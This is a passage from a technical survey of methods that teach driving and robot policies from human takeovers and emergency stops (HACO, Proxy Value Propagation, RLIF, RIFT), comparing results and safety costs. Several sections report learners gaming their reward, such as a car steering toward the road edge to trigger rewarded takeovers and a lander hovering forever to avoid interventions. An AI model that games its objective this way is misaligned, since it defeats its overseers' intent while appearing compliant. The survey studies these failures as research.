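The Pong results suggest that a learner might manage without a Blocker once it has stopped learning and always takes its most probable action, since only then did its attempts at catastrophe fall to zero. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) removed similar protection from a humanoid robot. They trained it in simulation with both a filter that corrected unsafe actions and a penalty that discouraged the policy from proposing them. They argue that a policy trained with only a filter may come to depend on it, and that a penalty alone doesn't prevent unsafe actions. The finished policy no longer learned or chose at random, and the real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. But engineers had written the safety rule as a formula, which is much harder to do when only a person can recognise the danger.

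Other researchers keep the filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy trains with the same learned filter that will protect it in use, so it can learn to do the task without triggering unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) reports a 99.95 per cent safety rate for a 29-joint humanoid walking while avoiding a protected area, with a 3 per cent loss of task reward.

*FAITH* also covers cases where no safe substitute action exists, which Saunders and colleagues excluded by their choice of games. In these cases, its filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm. After a strong push, the robot stopped trying to keep its balance and fell away from the area that represented a person.

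## Learning to drive from takeovers: HACO and Proxy Value Propagation

In *Trial without Error*, the overseer's safe action prevented an accident, but the learner never copied it. HACO and Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), two related methods for teaching a car to drive, use the person's action to protect the car and to train it. They also learn from the action the person overrode. Neither method needs a designed reward. Their developers tested them in driving simulators, which let them count collisions during training as well as afterwards.

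### HACO: a cost for needing help

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, describe HACO. A person sits at a steering wheel and watches a simulated car drive itself. If the car is heading for trouble, the person takes over by pressing a paddle beside the wheel. The learner has three goals:

1. Choose actions with a high proxy value. This is a learned value that rises for the person's actions and falls for the actions they overrode.
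2. Keep some variety in its actions, so that it explores whatever the person allows.
3. Avoid actions that lead to takeovers.

For the third goal, the system charges a cost at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the learner's action and the person's, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If both were braking in a straight line, the cost is 0. If the learner was accelerating and the person braked, it is 2. Only the direction counts, so a learner that brakes gently when the person brakes hard pays nothing.

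People react late, so the car may already be steering itself out of danger when the person presses the paddle. A flat penalty of 1 per takeover would be simpler, but it would apply to that correct action. When Li and colleagues tried it, the trained car never moved from its starting point.

With the full method, training took about 50 minutes. The person controlled 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, and the trained car reached its destination in 83 per cent of tests on new roads. When the person intervened less often but for longer, the success rate was 40 per cent. The trained cars also drove slowly and gave way too often. Li and colleagues think this is because teachers usually intervened by slowing the car down.

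### The takeover-seeking loophole

When Li and colleagues removed the third goal, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road and failed every test. During training, the person had always taken over at the edge. The person's actions had high values, so the learner could reliably reach them by driving badly.

Peng and colleagues, who developed PVP, had the same problem in a preliminary experiment with a simpler scheme, which gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, in this case by a factor of 0.99 per step. If the person drives indefinitely, the total is

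1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

A learner gets 0 if it drives well enough that nobody intervenes. The learner in the experiment therefore kept driving badly enough to trigger takeovers, and it learned nothing useful however much help it received.

The usual way of learning from rewards can't fix this by giving the overridden action a reward of −1, because it also needs the state that followed the action. The car never carried out the overridden action, so no such state exists, and trying the action to see what follows could be dangerous. RLIF avoids the problem by penalising the last action the learner carried out before the takeover.

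### How Proxy Value Propagation works

PVP, which Peng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, sets the values of actions directly instead of deriving them from rewards. At every step of a takeover, the learner continues to propose actions, although the car carries out only the person's. The system stores the state s, the learner's proposal aₙ and the person's action aₕ, and it trains the value function Q to minimise the average of

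(Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₙ) + 1)².

This pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the learner's proposal towards −1. If the car is drifting towards the kerb and the person steers four degrees left while the learner proposes going straight, the person's action gets a value near +1 and the learner's gets a value near −1. If both choose the same action, the two terms balance at 0, so the learner isn't penalised when the person holds the wheel longer than necessary.

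These labels cover only the states in which the person was driving. PVP spreads the values to other states through temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of each action to agree with the value of what follows. It adds a second loss, averaged over all the steps that the car carried out:

(Q(s, a) − 0.99 × max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′))².

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is any action available there, and Q̂ is a slightly older copy of the value function, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward to the target, but PVP uses no reward.

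Suppose the person's steering near the kerb has a value of 1. Under the second loss, an action that leads to that state one step later should have a value of 0.99. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so an action one second earlier should have a value of about 0.90, and one ten seconds earlier about 0.37. This also gives the learner values for stretches of road where nobody intervened.

PVP spreads only the value of the best next action backwards, so the −1 stays with the rejected action. This limits what PVP can learn about earlier mistakes. In the example of the car entering a bend too fast, the approach three seconds before the takeover gets a value of about 0.74 once the car has learned to steer hard. The loss doesn't mark the speed as a mistake unless, on another occasion, the person takes over earlier and brakes.

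PVP's first loss is closely related to HACO's. If Qₕ and Qₙ are the values of the person's action and the learner's, multiplying out the squares gives

2(Qₙ − Qₕ) + Qₕ² + Qₙ² + 2.

HACO minimises only the difference Qₙ − Qₕ, which can fall without limit as the two values move apart. The squared terms in PVP's loss keep the values bounded. Peng and colleagues argue that this matters when people make extreme movements, such as pushing a joystick to its limit, because unbounded values quickly lead the learner to copy those movements.

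PVP also trains on equal numbers of human-controlled and learner-controlled steps. Without this balance, the learner sometimes forgot how to pull away from a standstill, even after several demonstrations, because pulling away takes only a moment and makes up very little of the data.

### Results in MetaDrive

MetaDrive is a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. The learners trained on 50 scenes and were tested without human help on 50 others. In the main experiment, the teachers used a keyboard. The table also includes behavioural cloning and three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (TD3, SAC and PPO), which learned from a designed reward that favoured progress, speed and arrival and penalised crashes. "Collision cost" is the average per test drive.

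| Method | Human-controlled steps | Total steps | Test success | Collision cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 7.3% | 2.17 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 4.5% | 1.98 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 46.5% | 1.46 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 13.9% | 1.65 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 85.7% | 0.90 |
| TD3 | none | 1,000,000 | 70% | 0.47 |
| SAC | none | 1,000,000 | 82% | 0.73 |
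| PPO | none | 1,000,000 | 69% | 3.41 |

PVP reached the highest success rate and needed the least human driving among the methods that used a person. SAC came close to PVP's success rate, but it needed 25 times as many steps. HG-DAgger did much worse than PVP, even with more than twice as much human driving. This suggests that the overridden actions and the uninterrupted steps, which HG-DAgger discards, also contain useful information.

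However, the PVP car had nearly twice the collision cost of the TD3 car in tests. The TD3 car reached the destination less often, and if some of its drives ended early, it had less opportunity to collide. Even so, the table doesn't show that takeovers produced a safer trained driver than a designed reward did.

The exact figures are also uncertain. Peng and colleagues report results for the best version of each policy saved during training, which makes every method look slightly better than it should. They repeated the PVP experiment but ran each of the other takeover methods only once.

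HACO's low score is partly due to the keyboard. When Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a steering wheel, HACO succeeded in 35.5 per cent of tests and PVP in 80.8 per cent. With a gamepad, HACO succeeded in none and PVP in 92 per cent. But even with a wheel, HACO did far worse than the 83 per cent reported in its original paper, although the two papers share three authors. Each result came from one person and one run, so the choice of teacher may explain much of the difference.

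### CARLA and the parts that mattered

The researchers also trained a car in CARLA, another driving simulator, where the learner received an overhead image of the road and the teacher used a steering wheel. After 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them under human control, PVP reached the destination in 73 per cent of tests. IWR reached it in 60 per cent, HG-DAgger in 47 per cent and HACO in 40 per cent. TD3 and PPO never reached it, even after a million steps. Testing took place in the same town as training, so these results don't show whether the cars could drive elsewhere.

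Peng and colleagues then changed one part of PVP at a time.

| Version of PVP in CARLA | Test success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73% |
| With a designed reward added | 47% |
| Without the learner's uninterrupted steps | 33% |
| Without balanced training data | 33% |
| With a loss like HACO's, which doesn't limit values | 27% |
| With random variation in the learner's actions | 20% |

In MetaDrive, removing temporal-difference learning reduced PVP's success rate from 85.7 to 22 per cent, so most of its advantage there disappeared when values could no longer spread beyond the takeovers. The researchers seem to have run each altered version only once, so the order of the smaller differences is unreliable.

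Adding a designed reward to PVP didn't help in either simulator, and in MetaDrive success fell to 75.5 per cent. Peng and colleagues suspect that the reward conflicted with what the teachers wanted. In ICoPro, combining a reward with corrections usually helped. This may be because ICoPro's teachers corrected very few steps, which left the agent more to learn from the reward, whereas PVP's teacher in MetaDrive drove more than a third of the time.

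### Stress and the teacher's attention

Takeovers protect the car only while the person is paying attention. Peng and colleagues express this as a limit on how often something goes wrong at any step:

κ + ε × ψ.

Here κ is the probability that the learner does something wrong and the person lets it pass, ε is the person's own error rate while driving, and ψ is the intervention rate. If κ is 1 in 1,000, ε is 2 in 1,000 and the person drives 37 per cent of the time, the limit is about 1.7 errors per thousand steps, and missed interventions account for more than half of them. The formula doesn't guarantee that κ is small, and κ rises when the person is tired.

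Peng and colleagues asked five students, all with driving licences, to rate each method for stress from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning less stress. PVP scored 4.7, IWR 4.5, HG-DAgger 3.2 and HACO 2.3. PVP's lead over IWR is too small to mean much with five people, but HACO was clearly more stressful. HACO varies its actions at random to explore, so the car jittered and sometimes veered suddenly. PVP always takes the action with the highest estimated value, which makes the car easier to supervise. When the researchers added random variation to PVP in CARLA, the person had to control nearly twice as many steps, and the car still learned less.

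### Counting crashes

During training with a keyboard, PVP had a total collision cost of about 77, compared with 1,740 for TD3 and 24,340 for PPO. According to the paper's appendix, the cost rises by 1 at every time step in which the car is touching something. A two-second scrape along a barrier could therefore add 20 to the total, although Peng and colleagues describe these totals as numbers of crashes.

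The runs also had very different lengths. The table divides each total by the number of steps.

| Method | Steps | Share driven by a person | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person driving alone, keyboard | 30,000 | 100% | 39 | 1.3 |
| HG-DAgger, keyboard | 51,000 | 76% | 56 | 1.1 |
| IWR, keyboard | 45,000 | 79% | 52 | 1.2 |
| HACO, keyboard | 40,000 | 48% | 130 | 3.3 |
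| PVP, keyboard | 40,000 | 37% | 77 | 1.9 |
| PVP, gamepad | 40,000 | 19% | 21 | 0.5 |
| PVP, steering wheel | 40,000 | 26% | 12 | 0.3 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 1,740 | 1.7 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0% | 2,760 | 2.8 |
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 0% | 24,340 | 24.3 |

With a keyboard, PVP had about 23 times fewer collisions in total than TD3, but only because its training run was 25 times shorter. Its collision rate per step was slightly higher. Compared with PPO, PVP had about 317 times fewer collisions. The shorter run accounts for a factor of 25, and a lower collision rate per step accounts for a factor of nearly 13.

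Shorter training is still safer, because a car that learns to drive after an hour of corrections instead of a million steps of trial and error has fewer chances to hit something. But this benefit comes from how quickly the learner improves, whereas the usual argument for takeovers is that the person prevents imminent collisions.

The per-step averages probably understate that protection. PVP's average covers only the first 40,000 steps, when a learner is at its worst, while TD3's also includes hundreds of thousands of later steps, after it had learned to drive fairly well. If TD3 collided at five times its average rate during its first 40,000 steps, its total safety cost over that period would be about 350, compared with 77 for PVP. But the averages could also overstate the protection, since an untrained car that hardly moves has few collisions.

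The totals, on the other hand, may exaggerate PVP's advantage. The researchers chose to train the reward-based learners for a million steps, and SAC may have reached most of its final skill well before then. It would be fairer to count the collisions each learner had before it first reached the same success rate, or to compare all of them over the same number of early steps, but the published totals don't allow either.

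The controls also made a large difference. The cost with a keyboard was more than six times the cost with a steering wheel, and a person driving alone with the keyboard had a cost of 1.3 per thousand steps, so the teacher may have caused some of PVP's collisions. With a wheel, PVP's cost per step was about a sixth of TD3's. This is better evidence that takeovers prevent collisions, although it comes from a single run.

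With a keyboard as the control device for all three methods, HG-DAgger and IWR had fewer safety violations during training than PVP, probably because a person was driving more than three-quarters of the time. After training, their cars drove much worse than PVP's without a person, the same trade-off as with β in DAgger.

### Real robots in fifteen minutes

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) tested PVP4Real, an extended version of Proxy Value Propagation, on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. PVP4Real adds a loss that trains the policy to copy the person's actions directly. The robots started with no prior training and learned from 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, though each session took up to 15 minutes.

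In one task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor using only colour and depth images. The researchers ran 20 trials of each part and compared PVP4Real with a policy trained to imitate about 2,000 steps of demonstrations.

| Success rate in the corridor | Copying demonstrations | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
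| Stopping when a person steps out | 60% | 100% |

In the other task, the robots had to follow a person. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including sharp turns that the person had never made during training. The policy that copied demonstrations failed on every sharp turn, because the demonstrations almost never showed what to do after losing sight of the person. Takeovers should reduce this kind of distribution shift.

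The study shows that the method works with real cameras and real delays. The researchers don't report how many collisions happened during training, so the safety of that phase is unknown. On the real robots, they compared the method only with copying, not with scalar feedback. A 90 per cent success rate at avoiding a walking person would be far too low for a robot working among pedestrians without a supervisor.

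### When the driver makes mistakes

PVP assumes that the person always demonstrates a good action, so if the person oversteers, PVP gives oversteering a value of +1. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) propose a safeguard called PE-RLHF. When a person takes over, the system also calculates an action from standard traffic models, one for keeping a safe distance and one for changing lanes. It estimates the value of this action and of the person's, then carries out the better one. For example, if a person steered around a roadblock correctly but then drifted off the road, the traffic models would take control.

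Huang and colleagues prove that the combined driver performs at least as well as the traffic models alone. The proof relies on accurate value estimates, but these come from networks trained on earlier driving with a designed reward. If the estimates are wrong in an unusual situation, the system could overrule a person who is right. The safeguard also applies only after the person has taken over, so it doesn't help if they fail to notice the danger.

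The learner may also copy a teacher's excessive caution, as HACO's slow cars did. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of PVP only in the first stage of training. In the second stage, the learner explores with a designed reward, and the system returns control to the human-taught policy when its confidence in the new policy is too low. The learner can then discover, for instance, that overtaking a slow vehicle is better than staying behind it.

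### A learned gate and the missing button

The experiments with HACO and PVP compare takeovers with designed rewards, demonstrations and other takeover methods, but not with training on scores from a person pressing "good" or "bad". So they can't show whether corrections teach a car faster than human scores do. Some researchers treat argument as enough to settle which is safer. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), for example, point out in *HAIM-DRL* that a person who only evaluates behaviour leaves the car exposed to danger. But a person could score the car's driving and also have an emergency brake.

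The driving study that comes closest to filling the gap is by Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. Their method, AGSA, uses human verdicts to train a gate, a second learner that decides when to ask the person to take over:

1. The gate hands control to the person when it estimates that this will lead to better results than leaving the learner in control.
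2. The person judges whether the request was justified and drives for a fixed number of steps.
3. The person says whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one.
4. The gate learns from both judgements. The driving learner gets a reward of −1 for its last action before the handover and 0 otherwise, and it never copies the person.

The researchers tested AGSA in MetaDrive with students who knew little about the simulator and added random control delays to make driving harder. Each method trained for 20,000 steps.

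| Method | Steps needing the person's attention | Collision cost in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

AGSA's teachers also reported less anxiety, with an average of 2.0 out of 5 compared with 3.5 for PVP. But if nobody watches between requests, nobody can intervene when the gate misses a danger, which is how the Blocker failed in Road Runner. In this experiment, though, the collision cost was slightly lower than with constant supervision, perhaps because inexperienced people with delayed controls couldn't prevent many collisions.

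The verdicts in AGSA are about the gate's requests and the person's driving, so AGSA doesn't test a button for judging the car. In separate tests with simulated teachers and robot bodies, Xue and colleagues trained the learner directly on a reward derived from the teacher's comparisons. This version scored −3, 96 and 83 for three bodies, compared with 94, 118 and 87 for AGSA. The reward came from comparing stretches of the teacher's own behaviour, and the researchers think it was unreliable for the different actions the learner tried.

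The comparison between PVP and RLIF is more relevant to the value of a correction. In both, a person watched constantly and could take over, so the car had the same protection. PVP learned from the replacement actions, while RLIF learned only from the fact that the person intervened. They performed about equally well, which suggests the replacement actions of a clumsy driver add little. But both success rates were low, and training was only half as long as in PVP's own experiments, so the result may not hold for a skilled driver with a good steering wheel.

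## Learning only from the fact that a person intervened: RLIF and RIFT

In Xue and colleagues' driving test, PVP and RLIF performed about the same with inexperienced teachers, although only PVP learned from the teachers' driving actions. By the precision argument, a learner that ignores those actions should perform much worse, but RLIF's developers claim that it often does better without them.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, but it would be much better to avoid getting that close.

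### Turning an intervention into a reward

RLIF stands for Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback. It works as follows:

1. The learner acts while the teacher watches.
2. If the teacher intervenes, the learner's last action before the intervention gets a reward of −1. Every other action gets 0.
3. The teacher may control the machine for a few steps before handing it back. The system stores those steps too, with a reward of 0.
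4. The learner trains on all the stored data with off-policy reinforcement learning, which can use actions that somebody else chose. Its goal is to collect as few penalties as possible.

The value function spreads the penalty to earlier mistakes. Suppose the car in the earlier example enters the bend so fast that the driver will grab the wheel whatever the car does next. Every action then has a value near −1. With the same discount and step rate as in PVP, driving too fast three seconds before the takeover has a value of about −0.74. A slower approach that nobody interrupts has a value of 0, so the learner comes to prefer it.

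The teacher either intervenes at a given step or doesn't, which gives the learner at most one bit of information, far less than an accurate steering angle would. But the learner gets this signal at every step, and it doesn't depend on how well the teacher can drive.

### Teachers who judge well and act badly

To test this, Luo and colleagues built simulated teachers that used a policy to choose actions during takeovers and a separate value function to decide when to intervene. These teachers intervened with about 95 per cent probability when their action had a clearly higher estimated value than the learner's, and about 5 per cent otherwise. Other simulated teachers intervened at random.

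The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping. In the table, the pen scores are success rates, and a score of 100 on the other two tasks equals the performance of a reference expert. The last column gives the best result from four versions of DAgger and HG-DAgger.

| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF, value-based interventions | RLIF, random interventions | Best DAgger variant |
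|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | about 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | about 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopper | about 40 | 108 | 104 | 43 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Luo and colleagues say that RLIF is on average two to three times better than the best DAgger variants. That looks too high, since their task averages put RLIF at 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 times the strongest variant in each task.

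RLIF's advantage over the DAgger variants depends mainly on the teacher's skill. With the most skilled teachers, RLIF scored at most 26 per cent higher than the best variant, and on the walker it scored slightly lower. With the least skilled, it scored two to five times as much. DAgger variants copy the teacher, so with a bad teacher they ended up not much better than the teacher. RLIF could use a teacher that hardly managed to hop to train a learner that hopped as well as the reference expert.

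These results challenge the precision argument only when the teacher can't perform the task well, because a precise demonstration of a bad action isn't much use. When the teacher's actions were good, copying them worked about as well as learning from the timing of the interventions.

### How much of the result comes from timing

The researchers also varied how well the teacher judged the learner. On the walker, they combined three levels of walking skill with three levels of judgement.

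| Teacher's walking skill | Poor judgement | Medium judgement | Good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| Medium | 39 | 71 | 100 |
| Low | 34 | 67 | 103 |

The teacher's walking skill made almost no difference when its judgement was good. A teacher with good judgement but poor walking skill produced a better learner than one with the reverse, although the score of 79 varied a lot between runs.

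When the teacher's judgement was poor, however, its skill seemed to matter more. This suggests that the learner also learned from the takeovers. RLIF doesn't train the learner to copy them, but it stores them with a reward of 0, so the learner can discover that the teacher's actions lead to states where nobody intervenes.

The learner also started with demonstrations, which in simulation were 10 or 50 recordings of an expert policy, all with a reward of 0. This may explain why the hopper still averaged 91 with random interventions, which contain no information about mistakes. The recordings never carry a penalty but the learner's own actions sometimes do, so even random penalties push the learner towards behaviour that resembles the recordings. The RLIF experiments therefore don't fully separate the effect of intervention timing from the effect of the demonstrations.

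The simulated teachers were also an extreme case. The worst walker teacher scored about 20, but it decided when to intervene using the value function of an expert that scored about 110. The teachers for the DAgger variants instead intervened at random or when the learner's action differed enough from their own. RLIF therefore had better information, as well as a different way of using it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not fully represent human behaviour.

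### Twenty minutes on a real robot

They therefore also tested RLIF with a human teacher and a seven-joint robot arm. The arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using camera images, and, in a separate task, hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse and returned it by letting go.

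The robot learned to insert the peg in all 20 trials after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets. It unfolded the cloth in 95 per cent of trials after seven rounds. These results are good evidence that a person's interventions can serve as a reward on a real machine. The evidence on safety is weaker, because Luo and colleagues report no count of collisions or damage. They suggest that an expert's supervision might make online training safer, but leave this for future work.

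### What the theory assumes

Luo and colleagues also derive limits on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let V* be the total reward of the best policy, V_exp the total for the teacher's own actions, and V_ref the total for the policy behind the teacher's judgement. The limits are

RLIF: the smaller of (V* − V_ref) and (V* − V_exp), plus δε / (1 − γ)

DAgger: (V* − V_exp), plus δε / (1 − γ).

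Here δ is how much worse an action can be than the teacher's choice before the teacher objects, ε is how often the learner and the teacher choose differently, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the best possible policy earns 100, the teacher's own driving earns 60, and the teacher judges by the standard of a policy that earns 90. With δ = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 10, so RLIF falls short by at most 20 and DAgger by at most 50. These are worst cases, so the smaller limit doesn't guarantee that RLIF will do better in any particular task.

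The proof assumes that the teacher would never object to its own actions and that, in any state, it will probably intervene if the learner's action is worse than its own by more than δ. A human safety driver is unlikely to behave like this. A driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a lorry may not intervene when the car takes a slow route or waits too long at a junction.

### The lander that never lands

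*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied what happens when the teacher intervenes only when there is danger. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a marked area, the simulated teacher stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these interventions by keeping the lander away from the ground, so it never landed.

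The learner did what its reward asked for. Every policy that avoids interventions gets the same total of 0, whether it lands or hovers. Pronovost and colleagues describe this geometrically. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let φ(s, a) be the probability that the teacher then intervenes. The policy's intervention rate is

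I(d) = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × φ(s, a).

The possible values of d form a polytope, and the values for policies with the lowest intervention rate form one of its faces. Training only to avoid interventions does not favor any point on that face over another.

The teacher determines how large the face is. If the teacher objects to every action that differs from the best one, only a single policy is left. If the teacher objects to one bad action in one state, nearly every policy remains possible. The informativeness of the interventions depends on how much these remaining policies differ in the true reward r*, which Pronovost and colleagues measure as

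the largest value of the sum of [d(s, a) − d′(s, a)] × r*(s, a),

where d and d′ are any two policies on the face. This is the gap between the best and worst policies that avoid interventions, so a smaller gap means more informative interventions.

Suppose a delivery car gets a reward of 100 for a quick trip, 60 for a slow one and 0 for staying parked. If the driver intervenes only to prevent danger, all three behaviors may avoid intervention, and the gap in reward between the best and worst behaviors that do so is 100. If the driver also intervenes when the car stays parked, the gap is 40. If the driver accepts only the quick trip, the gap is 0.

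An action can also be ruled out without the teacher ever objecting to it, if it leads to a state where an intervention is unavoidable. For example, entering a bend too fast can be ruled out even if the driver doesn't intervene until the car is halfway round.

The learner can't calculate the gap because it doesn't know the true reward. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies works for every task. Whichever policy the learner chooses, another would have been better under some possible true reward.

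RLIF has a rule of this kind, although it isn't designed to reflect the task. Its learning algorithm favours varied actions, so it tends to learn the most random of the policies that avoid interventions. A lander far above the ground can fire its engines in many ways without triggering a stop, which probably explains why it stayed there.

### RIFT: staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' alternative is Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It starts with a prior policy π₀, usually one that has learned from demonstrations, and changes it only as much as needed to avoid interventions. At each step, the learner tries to maximise

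−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀),

where D measures how much the learner's action probabilities differ from the prior's, and ω sets how much this matters. If demonstrations have taught the prior to move towards the landing area, a learner that hovers pays a small cost at every step.

In Lunar Lander, the second term is roughly 0.2 times the squared distance between the learner's action and the prior's, on controls that run from −1 to 1. If the prior would set one engine control to 0.3 and the learner sets it to 0.8, the penalty for that step is 0.05, a twentieth of the penalty for an intervention. Deviating this much for a few steps is worthwhile if it prevents an intervention, but doing so for the whole flight would add up to a larger penalty than several interventions.

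In theory, the best solution to RIFT's objective has a lower intervention rate than the prior policy, unless the prior's rate is already as low as possible. RLIF has no such guarantee and can raise the rate if it gives too much weight to varied actions. RIFT's guarantee doesn't cover task success, which depends on what the prior has learned.

The experiments used emergency stops, so the learner never received a corrective action. The teacher was a program that knew the best policy and stopped the learner if

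(value of the best action) − (value of the learner's action) > B.

The teacher objects to small mistakes when the threshold B is low but only to serious ones when B is high, so a higher B makes its interventions less informative. The Lunar Lander experiments used B values of 1, 3 and 5. Other experiments used a simulated running robot and a two-legged walker.

RIFT did better than RLIF in all three environments, especially when the teacher tolerated large mistakes and the prior policy was good. RLIF did well when interventions were highly informative. In the running task, the robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly, whereas the one trained with RIFT ran faster.

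The prior in RIFT has to contain information about the task that the interventions don't already provide. Pronovost and colleagues trained one prior using only the intervention penalties, and it succeeded in nearly half of its attempts. RIFT hardly changed that success rate because the prior added no new information.

RIFT also can't learn about dangers that neither the teacher nor the prior covers. When the teacher stopped the lander only for movements linked to its horizontal motion, RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground. But when the teacher objected to descent speeds that the expert used, RIFT learned to land more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and it sometimes circled back to try again after a failed attempt.

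Pronovost and colleagues' version of RLIF was RIFT with ω set to 0, and it learned from emergency stops without the teacher's takeovers, so Luo and colleagues' original RLIF might not have failed as badly. The comparison suggests that the original learned some of the task from takeovers and demonstrations.

### Late, missed and needless interventions

People react late and make mistakes, so Pronovost and colleagues also simulated these faults. The table shows success rates measured after training, without the teacher.

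| Fault in the teacher's interventions | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps it should stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 80% of good attempts needlessly | 47% | 92% |
| Stops 99% of good attempts needlessly | 59% | 61% |

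Like the flat penalty that HACO's developers tried, a late intervention in RLIF may penalise the learner's recovery instead of its mistake. RIFT's prior policy limits this effect, because the learner needs repeated evidence before it moves far from what the prior would do. RLIF's results clearly collapsed at a delay of 32 steps, but the small differences between delays of 8 and 20 steps probably mean little because results varied widely between runs.

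The comparison doesn't include the prior policy's own success rate, so it isn't clear how much of RIFT's 99 per cent came from learning rather than from a prior that was already good.

Missed interventions do little harm to RIFT because they only weaken the penalty. If the teacher misses 99 per cent of bad steps, the average penalty for a bad step is 0.01 instead of 1, which the learner can still detect over a long training run. Needless interventions do more harm because they end the attempt, so the learner gets less data on what comes afterwards.

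The last results also show that a teacher can miss 99 per cent of dangerous actions and still train a good policy in simulation, but such a teacher would protect almost nobody on a road. RIFT may still learn from an intervention that comes 32 steps late, but if a car chooses ten actions a second, that delay is 3.2 seconds, and the car may already have crashed.

Pronovost and colleagues used simulation instead of human subjects because they couldn't precisely control how people would intervene. Their training runs lasted 2.5 million steps, which would require about 69 hours of supervision at ten steps a second. They leave tests with people for future work, so it isn't yet known whether RIFT could learn from the amount of feedback a person could realistically give.

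### Expert Intervention Learning: using both parts

RLIF and RIFT don't train the learner to copy the teacher's actions, which may waste useful information when the teacher is skilled. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), which introduced IWR, points out that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a difficult part of a task and hand back control once the robot is through it. The teacher's actions therefore show how to get past a difficulty that the timing of the intervention only locates.

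Expert Intervention Learning, the method in Spencer and colleagues' work on learning from intervention and silence, uses both. The learner estimates a cost for each action, where lower is better, and the system sorts its data into three groups:

- Actions that the teacher allowed should cost no more than 0.
- The learner's last actions before a takeover should cost more than 0.
- Each action by the teacher should cost less than any alternative in the same state.

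The system penalises the learner only for violating one of these conditions. For example, an allowed action with a cost of −2 adds nothing to the loss, while one with a cost of 3 adds 3.

In the driving experiments, the second group covered the 15 steps before a takeover, or about three metres of driving, to avoid treating the drift just before a takeover as approved behaviour. The researchers chose 15 because the car planned 15 steps ahead, a period usually much longer than the teacher's reaction time.

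Spencer and colleagues prove separate results for learning from the timing of interventions and learning from the teacher's actions. With timing alone, a learner can become nearly as good at avoiding interventions as its set of policies allows, even if the teacher has only an emergency stop. With the teacher's actions alone, it can learn to recover well but may be arbitrarily bad at avoiding trouble in the first place. The lander that never lands would meet the guarantee for timing, because any behaviour that needs no intervention counts as a success.

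Without the timing information, Expert Intervention Learning becomes HG-DAgger, so comparing the two shows what timing adds. In simulation, using the timing information reduced the learner's error for the same amount of expert driving. Spencer and colleagues then used a human expert to train a physical one-tenth-scale car to make a right turn.

| Method | Expert steps before collision-free driving | Total steps | Jerkiness after training | Average distance from obstacles |
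|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | never within 1,680 | never within 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

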